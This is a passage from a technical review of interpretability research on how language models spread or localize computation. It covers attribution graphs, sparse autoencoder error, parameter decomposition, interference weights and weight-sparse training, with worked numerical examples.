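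Some heads read mainly from the subject, "Colosseum", and raise the scores of things associated with it, such as Italy and Rome, whatever the question is. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still promotes "basketball". Other heads read mainly from the relation, "country of", and raise the scores of many countries, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both, and the MLP blocks also promote countries in general.

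These made-up logits show how two sources that each favour a wrong answer can add up to the right one:

| Information from (illustrative logits) | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject, "Colosseum" | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| The relation, "country of" | 2.0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Total | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

Measuring only the margin of Italy over Spain would credit the subject with 2.0 and the relation with −0.2. With the margin of Italy over Rome, the subject gets −0.5 and the relation 2.0. Chughtai and colleagues similarly criticize the use of the margin for the names task in GPT-2 small, because it leaves out how the model predicts that the next word should be a name.

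Chughtai and colleagues found that different kinds of contribution overlap on the right answer. Direct logit attribution would split any answer into a sum, so additivity alone is not a discovery. They compare this overlap to testing whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit gives a point if the number is divisible by 2, another gives a point if it is divisible by 3, and the model answers yes above 1.5 points. It therefore answers yes only if both conditions hold, as with 12, which gets two points. The numbers 4 and 9 get one each.

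The division of heads into types depends partly on a threshold the researchers chose. They called a head a subject head if its average contribution from the subject was more than ten times its contribution from the relation, and a relation head if the reverse was true. The difference between the two sources is more clearly a property of the model, since the output of relation heads hardly changed when the subject did. The evidence comes from a small, handwritten set of facts, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens. They also concentrated on the heads with the largest contributions, so the evidence that contributions add together is stronger than the evidence that a very large number of heads contribute.

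### Many neurons, one direction

Other behaviours look diffuse only because of the unit of analysis. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), researchers at Anthropic studied traits of chatbots' answers, such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. They had a model answer the same questions twice, first with instructions that encouraged the trait and then with instructions that discouraged it. They averaged the residual stream over each set of answers and subtracted the second average from the first. In Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models they tested, the resulting vector has 3,584 entries. Adding a multiple of this vector to the residual stream made answers more sycophantic, and subtracting it made them less so.

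Switching off any one of the vector's 3,584 entries would probably change little, but adjusting a single number, the amount of activity along the vector, is enough to control the trait.

Like the truthfulness edits, successful steering does not show what sets that number in a normal conversation. Hundreds of heads and neurons might each add a little activity along the vector. The trait's origins would then be diffuse, even though later layers read it from a single vector.

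### A city, its state and the capital

Some tasks have intermediate steps that researchers can identify and change. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". They used an attribution graph, which estimates how features influence one another, and found a path from features for Dallas, through features for Texas, to features that promote the word "Austin".

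They tested this path by intervening on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model represents the state as a separate step. But the graph also contained a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin, which contributed to the answer too.

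Arora and colleagues found comparable steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. From their 257 neurons for the Dallas question, they chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Changing the activations of five of these groups changed the model's top answer. The Texas group contained only two neurons, and suppressing them made the model name the capitals of other states.

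So a very small set of neurons can control one step. The whole diagram is simple partly because the researchers left out the other 234 neurons. Their threshold also excluded any neuron that supplied less than 0.5% of the score they were tracing, however many such neurons there were.

### How the choice of tasks affects the picture

These tasks suit the methods researchers used to study them. Nikankin et al. and Naganna et al. identified their circuits from prompts that the model answered correctly, which favours cases where the contributions support the same answer. Researchers also have obvious candidate rules to test for numbers, such as ranges, remainders and digits, but no comparable list to explain why a model writes "however" instead of "but".

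The selection of case studies can hide diffuse decisions as well as exaggerate how tidy the localized ones are. Researchers can report a bag of heuristics when they can name most of them. If thousands of neurons contributed to an answer without any recognizable pattern, the same procedure would leave them unclassified, as it did with 9% of the arithmetic neurons. These case studies are therefore a poor guide to how common diffuse decisions are.

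In one of Lindsey and colleagues' medical examples, the prompt describes a 45-year-old man with fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles, and the model suggests asking about chest pain. Some of the graph makes clinical sense, since features for swollen ankles and breathlessness activate features for heart failure. But features for acute coronary syndrome also promote "chest", even though they receive only weak input from any of the listed symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues report that the model seems to use many heuristics in parallel on such prompts, some more clinically sound than others.

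They also say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are a biased sample. The other three quarters may include diffuse decisions, or the method may have missed the features that mattered.

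## How much sparse feature circuits leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got no satisfying insight from attribution graphs for about three quarters of the prompts they tried. How much a graph leaves out depends on how researchers find its features and connect them.

### Rewriting activity as a few features

Single neurons are awkward units for a graph because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes the same activity using features instead. For an activation vector x, it computes

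z = σ(E(x − b) + e)

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder E gives every feature a score. The selection rule σ sets most of these scores to zero, and the remaining ones are the coefficients z. Each column of D is one feature's direction, so the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of a few directions plus a constant. Both b and e are learned constants. Training brings x̂ as close as possible to x while keeping few features active. The difference x − x̂ is the reconstruction error.

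SAEs differ in how they choose which scores to keep. A TopK SAE keeps the k highest positive scores, for instance 16 out of 32,768. A JumpReLU SAE keeps every score above a threshold, which it learns separately for each feature.

An SAE describes activity at one point in the network but not the computation that produced it. A transcoder reads the input to an MLP block and predicts the block's output as a sum of a few features, so it can replace the block. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The paper's largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model has 10 million features, about 88 of them active on a typical token. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million, with about 235 active.

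The reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku. Errors of this size matter once they pass through many layers. When the researchers replaced all the MLP blocks of the 18-layer model with transcoder features, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts. (They had picked prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so these were harder to match than average.)

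### Building and pruning an attribution graph

To get closer to the original model, Ameisen and colleagues build a separate *local* replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and hold its attention weights and normalization factors fixed. Then, at each layer and token position, they add an error node equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version of it. With these corrections, the local model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

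Fixing the attention weights and normalization makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The edge from feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. The edges into a feature add up to its score before the threshold. Suppose a Texas feature has a score of 4.0, of which 2.5 comes from Dallas features, 0.7 from other features and 0.8 from error nodes. The graph then accounts for four fifths of the score. The remaining fifth is a dead end, because an error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones.

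Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge, scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and multiply the values along each path to the output. A node's influence is the sum of these products over all its paths. By default, they keep the most influential nodes until these account for about 80% of the total influence, then prune the edges in a similar way. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

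Pruning therefore discards small contributors by design. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, the graph shrinks like this:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features or input tokens still in the graph, weighted toward nodes with more influence on the output. With the first 27 nodes, the score is 0.58, and adding another 209 raises it by only 0.29. So this answer depends on a few major nodes and many minor ones, and the default diagram leaves out most of the minor ones.

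### How complete the graphs are

For an example prompt about telephone interviews with patent examiners, the unpruned graph has a completeness score of 0.80. Ameisen and colleagues also report a stricter replacement score, the share of influence on the output that they can trace back to input tokens rather than to error nodes. For the same graph it is 0.61. Small gaps compound across steps, so if features supply 0.80 of the input at every step, one can trace 0.64 of the influence back two steps and 0.51 back three.

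Cross-layer transcoders help mainly by shortening the paths. With single-layer transcoders, the completeness score for this prompt is almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score falls to 0.37. On another prompt, the average path has 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with single-layer ones. But the shorter graph may hide real steps. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the single-layer graph contains a chain of seven Copenhagen features that seem to amplify one another, and the cross-layer graph collapses the chain into features in layer 1.

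A high score also doesn't guarantee that the graph describes the original model's mechanism. To test this, the researchers made the same small change in the local model and in the original and compared the effects. They pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs did better over a few layers. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature.

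Some failures come from error nodes. When a prompt asked for malware in scrambled capitals and misspelled words, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. Holding the attention weights fixed can also hide a decision, even when there are few error nodes. Asked in which year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku answered "B". The graph shows information passing from option B to the answer. But the actual decision was which option to attend to, and the graph doesn't show why attention went to 1945 rather than to 1776 or 1865.

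If the transcoder has no feature for something the model computes, the model can also appear not to compute it. Lindsey and colleagues found that, in about half of the poems they examined, Haiku activates features for a rhyming word before it starts the line that will end with that word. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

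Dictionaries can also make a decision look more diffuse. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became narrower as the dictionary grew. One variable that promotes "during" might therefore appear as a dozen weaker contributors. The researchers group similar features by hand to compensate, so the number of boxes in a published diagram depends partly on their judgement.

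### Features just below the cutoff

Attribution graphs normally include only the features active on the prompt. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) tests what happens to the inactive features when an experimenter intervenes.

Suppose a TopK SAE keeps two features, and the three highest scores are 5.0, 2.0 and 1.9. An intervention earlier in the network lowers the second score to 1.9 and raises the third to 2.0. Each of these scores changes by only 0.1, but the second feature's coefficient drops from 2.0 to 0 and the third's rises from 0 to 2.0. A standard attribution graph keeps the original selection of features fixed, so it predicts that the second coefficient will fall to 1.9 and the third will stay at 0.

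Such swaps were common in five public pairs of TopK SAEs on adjacent layers of small Pythia models. Zeroing one active feature changed which features the next SAE selected in 74 to 89% of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left accounted for an average of 73 to 84% of the squared change in the coefficients. Reducing a feature by 10% instead of zeroing it changed the selection in only 19 to 25% of cases.

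Li's *margin graph* predicts the change in every feature's score, including the inactive ones, then reapplies the selection rule. When a feature was zeroed on the main Pythia-70M pair, this cut the median error from 0.739 to 0.121. The error is relative to the size of the true change, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change. Both numbers are for TopK SAEs. On a pair that keeps every positive score, the coefficients do not jump, and the standard graph's error was only 0.075. JumpReLU features can also jump when they cross their thresholds, but Li did not measure them.

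On subject–verb agreement, the margin graph predicted features better than the standard graph but predicted the output less accurately. Li tested this by inserting each graph's predicted coefficients into the model and comparing the resulting change in the margin with the real one. Over 4,893 interventions, the average error was 0.146 logits for the standard graph and 0.285 for the margin graph. Predicting no change at all gave an error of 0.237, which is smaller than the margin graph's.

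The reconstruction error explains this result. When one feature replaces another, the SAE's reconstruction changes abruptly even though the model's real activity barely changes. At the median, features entering and leaving changed the reconstruction by 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the activity itself changed. The reconstruction error changes in the opposite direction and cancels the excess, but Li's test kept the error fixed at its original value, so the excess remained. Local replacement models also hold their error nodes constant, which may be one reason their predictions get worse over several layers.

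Some of the remainder is therefore a by-product of the dictionary. It changes whenever the selection changes, so it isn't a fixed set of undiscovered causes. Ignoring these changes makes predictions much less accurate. In another test, Li predicted effects two layers ahead. When only the predicted features were passed through the middle layer, the error was 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph, compared with 0.053 when using the full residual stream.

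The cutoff also makes graphs hard to compare. Li trained SAEs from different random starting points and translated the features of one into combinations of another's. The translation reproduced 85% of the first SAE's graph, measured by squared edge strength, when it could use all of the second SAE's features, but 47% when it could use only the selected ones. Adding back the 10% of unselected features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the difference. Two graphs can therefore list different features for the same computation because different features happened to fall just above the cutoff.

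### Splitting the weights instead of the activity

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide up the model's weights rather than its activity. They work with the interpretability company Goodfire and call their method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each subcomponent measures how much of the direction v is present in the incoming activity and adds a proportional amount of the direction u to the output. The correction Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps Δ small.

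When VPD was applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, 9,972 of the 38,912 subcomponents allowed ended up in use. On average, 205 of these (2.1%) were important at any one token position. Allowing up to four times as many subcomponents did not increase the number in use, so VPD seems to avoid the splitting that affected the "during" features.

Some computations also look less spread out in these units. Most of the heads in the model's second attention layer help bring in information from recent tokens. Removing the interaction between one pair of subcomponents, each spanning several heads, eliminated this attention to recent tokens wherever it had been moderate or strong. A researcher removing one head at a time could easily have mistaken this interaction for several separate contributions.

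VPD gives each subcomponent an importance between 0 and 1 at each position. An importance of 0 means that an experimenter can remove the subcomponent, partly or completely, without changing the output. The definition is strict because this must hold when removing any combination of unimportant subcomponents, not just all of them at once.

Suppose that A adds 2.0 to a margin and B subtracts 2.0. Removing both leaves the margin unchanged, so A and B would pass as unimportant in a test that removes all supposedly unimportant parts together. But removing only A lowers the margin by 2.0, and removing only B raises it by 2.0, so both are important under the strict rule. If P and Q are backup copies of each other, at least one must also count as important under this rule, because removing both changes the output.

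Thousands of parts have too many combinations to test, so during training VPD removes random amounts of the unimportant subcomponents and also searches for the combinations of removals that do the most damage.

### Pretraining compute recovered

*Pretraining compute recovered* is one measure of how much of the model the important parts explain. The researchers measure how well the reduced model predicts text, then find the point in the original model's training when it was equally good. If the original did so after a tenth of its training, the reduced model has recovered 10% of the compute.

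| Subcomponents left on | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones in full, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Any with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token. A loss of 2.71 corresponds to a typical probability of about 6.7%, and a loss of 3.02 to about 4.9%. A model's loss falls quickly at the start of training and slowly later, so a small increase in loss can remove most of the recovered compute. Leaving out Δ alone raises the loss by only 0.01, but this is equivalent to 18% less compute.

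The drop from 82% to between 8 and 27% is more informative. All the subcomponents together nearly reproduce the model, so the knowledge is somewhere among them. But the 205 or so that count as important at a given position leave out a lot, and the thousands of "unimportant" ones supply the difference. (This is still a good result by current standards. Braun and colleagues point out that replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature SAE recovered only 10%.)

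The decomposition also fails under a long enough search for harmful combinations. With 20 search steps, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83. With 160 steps it was 25.3, and with 320 it was 40.2, by which point the output had almost nothing in common with the original. The researchers accept that the decomposition is not robust to such long searches, but argue that complete robustness might not be desirable.

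There is good reason to agree with them. Suppose 10,000 parts each change a margin by 0.001, half upwards and half downwards. Removing a random half typically changes the margin by about 0.05, while a search that finds and removes all 5,000 supporting parts changes it by 5.0. A long search can therefore do a lot of damage even if every part is negligible by itself. We would expect this failure in a model with many tiny contributions, but it doesn't prove that they exist, because removing extreme combinations of parts may also cause failures by pushing the network into states that no text would produce.

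### Six parts or 150

The strict rule makes a large difference for single predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Braun and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that would preserve this prediction with everything else switched off, and found six. Four carry information about gender from "princess" to the next position, and two respond to "lost" by making a pronoun more likely. With only these six active, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895.

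But when the researchers searched for harmful ways to switch the other subcomponents back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six subcomponents are enough to promote "her" but not to suppress the alternatives that other subcomponents promote. A set chosen to withstand the search had 150 subcomponents, and the search still lowered the probability to 0.443.

A second example suggests that the other 144 parts matter even without an artificial attack. After "< u , v", the model predicts a closing bracket with probability 0.547. The small circuit has 14 parts and the robust one has 158, including several that write the output of the second attention layer and are absent from the small circuit. Removing those attention parts made no difference to the prediction when the rest of the network was switched off, but removing them from the intact model cut the probability to 0.015.

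This is also a reason for caution about the small circuits found by other methods, many of which test a circuit with all the omitted parts in a single fixed state. Still, 150 parts out of nearly 10,000 is a small share, and removing one of them, which carries the information about gender, made the model predict "his". Many parts contribute to the prediction, but a few have a large effect.

### Dark matter

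Researchers often call the activity that a dictionary fails to reconstruct "dark matter". Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied it in three models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They tried to predict the SAE's error from the original activation vector using a linear map. An undiscovered feature is a direction in that vector, so a linear map should capture much of its contribution to the error.

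About half of the error was predictable in this way, although the share ranged from 15 to 72% depending on the SAE. The linear part shrank as the dictionaries grew, as expected if larger dictionaries find more of the missing features. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant across dictionaries of very different sizes, as long as the number of active features was the same.

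SAEs trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed it less well and found less interpretable features than those trained on the linear part. But leaving out either part made the model's predictions worse, roughly in proportion to the part's size.

More specialized dictionaries reduce the total error without removing the nonlinear part. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general SAEs with ones trained on clinical text. The clinical SAEs left a smaller error on such text, but a larger share of that error was nonlinear. Engels and colleagues had more success using features from earlier layers to predict the nonlinear error, which suggests that some of it has structure a single-layer dictionary cannot capture.

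### Connections that are mostly noise

Even with perfect features, the connections between them would be hard to identify. A model represents more features in the residual stream than the stream has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Suppose the directions of features A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.2. When A is active at a strength of 5.0, anything that reads along B's direction receives 1.0, even though B is absent. A therefore appears to be connected to everything that reads B.

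*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, calls such connections interference weights. It describes them as essentially noise, because they exist in the model but make its predictions worse or at least no better. One of the note's two definitions compares each weight with the weight an ideal, uncrowded model would have, and the other measures whether removing the weight raises or lowers the loss. In the toy models, real and interference weights could be equally large, so size alone did not separate them.

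Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found the same thing in a one-layer model trained on real text. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The model still completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". Of the three routes to the output, the direct route scores "Mrs" highest, attention scores "ely" highest and the MLP block scores "ATION" highest, but all three give "E" a fairly high score.

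Writing out every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs turned the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. Removing the 70% with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Yet in a random sample, 47.6% of the weights were helpful on average. By one estimate, 2.43% of the weights would provide 90% of the total benefit, but reaching 99% would take 13.6%, or about 45 million weights.

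They conclude that the model is still dense in these units, and suspect that better units would make it sparser. The total covers all kinds of text, so it does not show how many weights any one prediction needs. It does show that a tail of weak connections can be partly useful and partly noise. If so, some of the small, opposing contributions that make real models look like case C are probably interference. They still affect the margin, so an exact account of the output has to include them, though an account of what the model has learned may not need to. Olah and colleagues suggest that safety researchers may be able to ignore interference weights, but say they are not fully convinced.

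### Missing features or many small contributions

The optimistic view is that the remainder is mostly a shortcoming of the tools. Larger dictionaries reduce the linear part of the error, cross-layer transcoders make more of each path traceable, and VPD finds compact units that span several attention heads. The other view is that much of the remainder is real diffuse computation, which no dictionary will reduce to a short list. The plateau in the nonlinear error, the poor performance of the important subcomponents on their own, and the millions of slightly helpful weights fit this view.

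None of this evidence is decisive. A plateau may only mean that SAEs are the wrong kind of dictionary, and Li's results show that the selection rule creates some of the error. VPD's training rewards short lists, so it may have left out parts that matter. Even if nothing were left out, decisions could still be diffuse, because hundreds of well-understood features could each contribute a little to an answer.

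A better test would target one decision. An experimenter could take the reconstruction error from "The parents", insert it into a run on "The parent" without changing the recognized features, and measure how far the margin between "are" and "is" moves. If the margin hardly moves, even a large error is irrelevant to this choice. If it moves a lot, the experimenter could then insert the error one direction at a time. A single direction that produces most of the effect across many sentences would be a missing feature. If the effect is still spread over hundreds of directions and grows in proportion to the number inserted, that would be evidence of diffuse computation.

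In a similar test with VPD, the loss was 2.99 with each subcomponent scaled by its importance and 2.72 with all of them fully on. Restoring random amounts of the missing contributions, about half on average, lowered the loss to 2.84, a little over halfway to 2.72. Either many small effects adding up or a few large effects averaged over a lot of text would give about this result.

The spread of results on a single prompt would distinguish these cases. Suppose the unimportant parts together add 1.0 to a margin. If one part supplies all of it, switching off a random half of the parts leaves either 0 or 1.0. If a thousand parts supply 0.001 each, doing so nearly always leaves between 0.45 and 0.55. If the parts are backups for one another, their contribution should usually stay close to 1.0.

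## Why training spreads computation, and what forced sparsity changes

Training adjusts a network's weights to improve its predictions. Usually nothing in this process favours using few of the network's parts, and some standard elements of training favour using many. To find out how much of this spread is avoidable, researchers have trained models with limits on how many weights, neurons or connections they can use.

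### Why a penalty on weights favours sharing

Developers usually train language models with weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. This has a similar effect to penalizing the sum of the squared weights.

Suppose n parts carry identical signals, and a later unit multiplies each signal by a weight and adds up the results. The weights have to sum to c. For any such weights,

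w₁² + … + wₙ² = c²/n + (w₁ − c/n)² + … + (wₙ − c/n)²

The squared differences on the right cannot be negative, and they all vanish only when every weight equals c/n. The penalty is therefore smallest when the parts share the work equally, and its minimum is c²/n. For c = 1:

| Arrangement | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values | Number of nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
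| Ten weights of 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 weights of 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |

A penalty on absolute values is the same for these arrangements, while a limit on the number of nonzero weights favours the first. Equal sharing is diffuse in the strict sense. All 100 parts carry the same signal, but removing one still lowers the total by 1% because the other weights do not change to compensate.

This argument assumes that the parts already carry the signal, but weight decay also penalizes the incoming weights that produce it. Suppose a neuron multiplies its input by a and the result by b, so that it contributes ab. One neuron with a = b = 1 contributes 1, with a penalty of 1² + 1² = 2. A hundred neurons with a = b = 0.1 contribute 0.01 each, which also adds up to 1, and their total penalty is 100 × (0.1² + 0.1²) = 2. The squared penalty, too, is now the same either way. Weight decay therefore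 pushes a network toward reading from many parts that already carry a signal, but does little to make it build those copies.

### More features than neurons

Superposition is another possible cause. A space with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but for a far larger number of nearly perpendicular ones. If only a few features are active at a time, a network can give each of many thousands its own direction and suffer only small errors from the overlaps. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe the hypothesis as the idea that dense models approximate a much larger, untangled sparse network. (A dense model is an ordinary one, in which nearly all the weights are nonzero.)

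Under superposition, each feature involves many neurons and each neuron contributes to many features. Removing one neuron therefore slightly damages many unrelated computations, and the overlaps create the interference weights described earlier. But a decision that seems to depend on hundreds of neurons may depend on only a handful of features. If superposition is the main cause of spreading, most decisions should look localized once researchers find the right units.

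### Ensembles of short paths

A third explanation comes from the way residual networks add things up. With two blocks, the output is x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)). If the blocks were linear, this would expand to

x + f₁(x) + f₂(x) + f₂(f₁(x))

which has four paths from input to output. Each further block doubles the number of paths, and removing a block leaves half of them intact.

In 2016 Andreas Veit and colleagues proposed that residual image networks behave like ensembles of such paths. They found that deleting most single blocks from a trained residual network hardly affected its accuracy, but deleting a layer from an older kind of network without shortcuts ruined its accuracy. As they deleted more blocks from the residual network, its errors rose gradually. In a 110-layer residual network, most of the training signal came through paths only 10 to 34 layers long.

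Transformers have the same additive structure, so this view predicts that they should keep working after losing one layer and degrade gradually as more are removed. It makes no prediction about the inside of a block, which could rely on one neuron or on thousands. It also doesn't settle whether the surviving paths are backups or were each already supplying a small share of the output.

### Training with few weights

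Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested what happens when a network has too few nonzero weights to spread its computation. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They tightened the limit gradually over the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero. They kept weight decay on, but duplicating a computation now left fewer weights for other computations.

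Gao and colleagues then gave the models 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss with everything outside it fixed at its average. They found that circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

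The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the string. These components have 41 connections in all, so even here most of the connections serve other purposes.

The factor of 16 refers to connections, which Gao and colleagues define as nonzero weights. In a dense model, nearly every connection between retained units counts, so a dense circuit would have more connections than a sparse one even with the same number of units. In a 2026 LessWrong post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the comparison but counted units instead. Sparse models still had smaller circuits on a pronoun task and a simplified names task. On a third task, deciding whether a sentence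 should end in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller than on the other tasks.

The same researcher's search also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The circuit was over 95% accurate, although the model had never learned this rule. It used about 30 units, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task. A small circuit may therefore reflect the flexibility of the search as well as how the model works.

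If many units each push the output slightly towards the right answer, a circuit can keep a few of them and let the final rescaling step enlarge their contribution. In another of the post's tests, the researcher prevented this by holding the rescaling factors at their original values, and the circuits needed to reach the same loss were much larger. Decisions in weight-sparse models may therefore be less concentrated than their smallest circuits suggest. The researcher treats these results as problems with the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising.

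Some spreading remained even in the circuits that Gao and colleagues published. On harder tasks, concepts were often spread across several units that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. In a circuit for counting brackets, one attention layer largely repeated the previous one's output, and the researchers removed the later layer by hand and scaled up the earlier one to compensate. They suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a network, or that their models were still too narrow, since they had only thousands of channels, while sparse autoencoders can have millions of features.

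Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, because graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros do little to speed them up. A post on the same line of work, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, gives the main reason to use the method anyway, which is that it is a straightforward way to be sure that the interactions are sparse and free of interference weights.

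### Limiting the number of active neurons

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits neuron activity instead of weights. Its main model has five layers and was trained on short children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active keep their values at each token.

After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 0.98. With only 11 neurons left on, it kept 95% of that probability, and with only those 11 switched off, the probability fell to a fifth. For 14 of 15 more prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to keep 95% of the probability. The median circuit had 12 neurons.

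Few of the model's about 41,000 neurons can contribute to any one answer. If each of the ten words in the prompt is one token, at most 400 neuron activations are nonzero (10 tokens × 5 layers × 8 active neurons), so the 11 neurons are roughly 3% of that maximum. The attention heads also keep running throughout. Korznikov and colleagues did not compare these circuits with circuits from their dense models, and Arora and colleagues found compact neuron circuits in an ordinary model, so the limit on activity may not be why these circuits have so few neurons.

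Backups also remained under forced sparsity. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons were enough to preserve 96% of the probability of "mirror". Removing those three still left 90% of it, and removing a circuit of 20 neurons left more than 60%.

The limit made single neurons easier to understand. A language model wrote a description of each neuron from examples of text that activated it, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new examples. Its predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for a dense model with the same loss (guessing would give 50%). They were right 67% of the time for a dense model with as many neurons per layer as the sparse one, 8,192. Adding neurons alone therefore did little to separate the features, perhaps because the dense model used the extra neurons to represent more features.

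Korznikov and colleagues also used their model for a controlled test of superposition. They took one sparse layer and trained an ordinary dense layer with an eighth as many neurons to reproduce its output. When a given sparse neuron was active, about 20 of the dense layer's 1,024 neurons accounted for 80% of that layer's activity. Each dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron responded to features for body parts and for expressions of time, among others.

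An output that eight sparse neurons produce could thus involve as many as 160 dense ones (8 × 20). Someone who examined only the dense layer might call the computation diffuse, although eight terms describe it exactly. The experiment shows that compression can cause this kind of spreading, but it doesn't establish whether ordinary models have a sparse description, because this layer copied one that was sparse by construction.

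### Removing attention from a trained model

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) starts with two trained models, GPT-2 and OLMo-7B. It adds a gate, either open or shut, to every attention edge, meaning one head's connection from one token to another. Further training then minimizes the number of open gates while keeping the loss close to its original value.

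GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention edges and OLMo kept 0.44%. Loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo, although small increases in loss can be equivalent to a lot of training compute.

On a task of copying a letter sequence, Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads to explain 90% of the original GPT-2's behaviour, but only 9 for the sparse version. Across their other tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. We would expect fewer edges when most of the gates are shut, so the reduction in heads is more informative, even though it is smaller.

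Draye and colleagues compared GPT-2's most important attention heads before and after the extra training, and found that only 40 to 50% were the same on two standard tasks. They conclude that the training reorganized the computation rather than merely removing unimportant edges. The new model does without 99% of GPT-2's attention edges, but the original may well have been using many of them.

### Many copies or many signals

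If removing any single neuron from a layer has no effect but removing all of them does a lot of damage, the layer might contain many copies of a few signals, or it might spread many different signals over its neurons. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) uses a low-rank test to tell these cases apart.

The models in this study have 12 layers and 125 million parameters, and they use units that perform simple logical operations in place of most ordinary neurons. An intersection unit multiplies the outputs of two detectors, each between 0 and 1, so it is active only when both detectors are. Removing one intersection unit typically barely changed the loss, but removing all of them raised it by 0.65.

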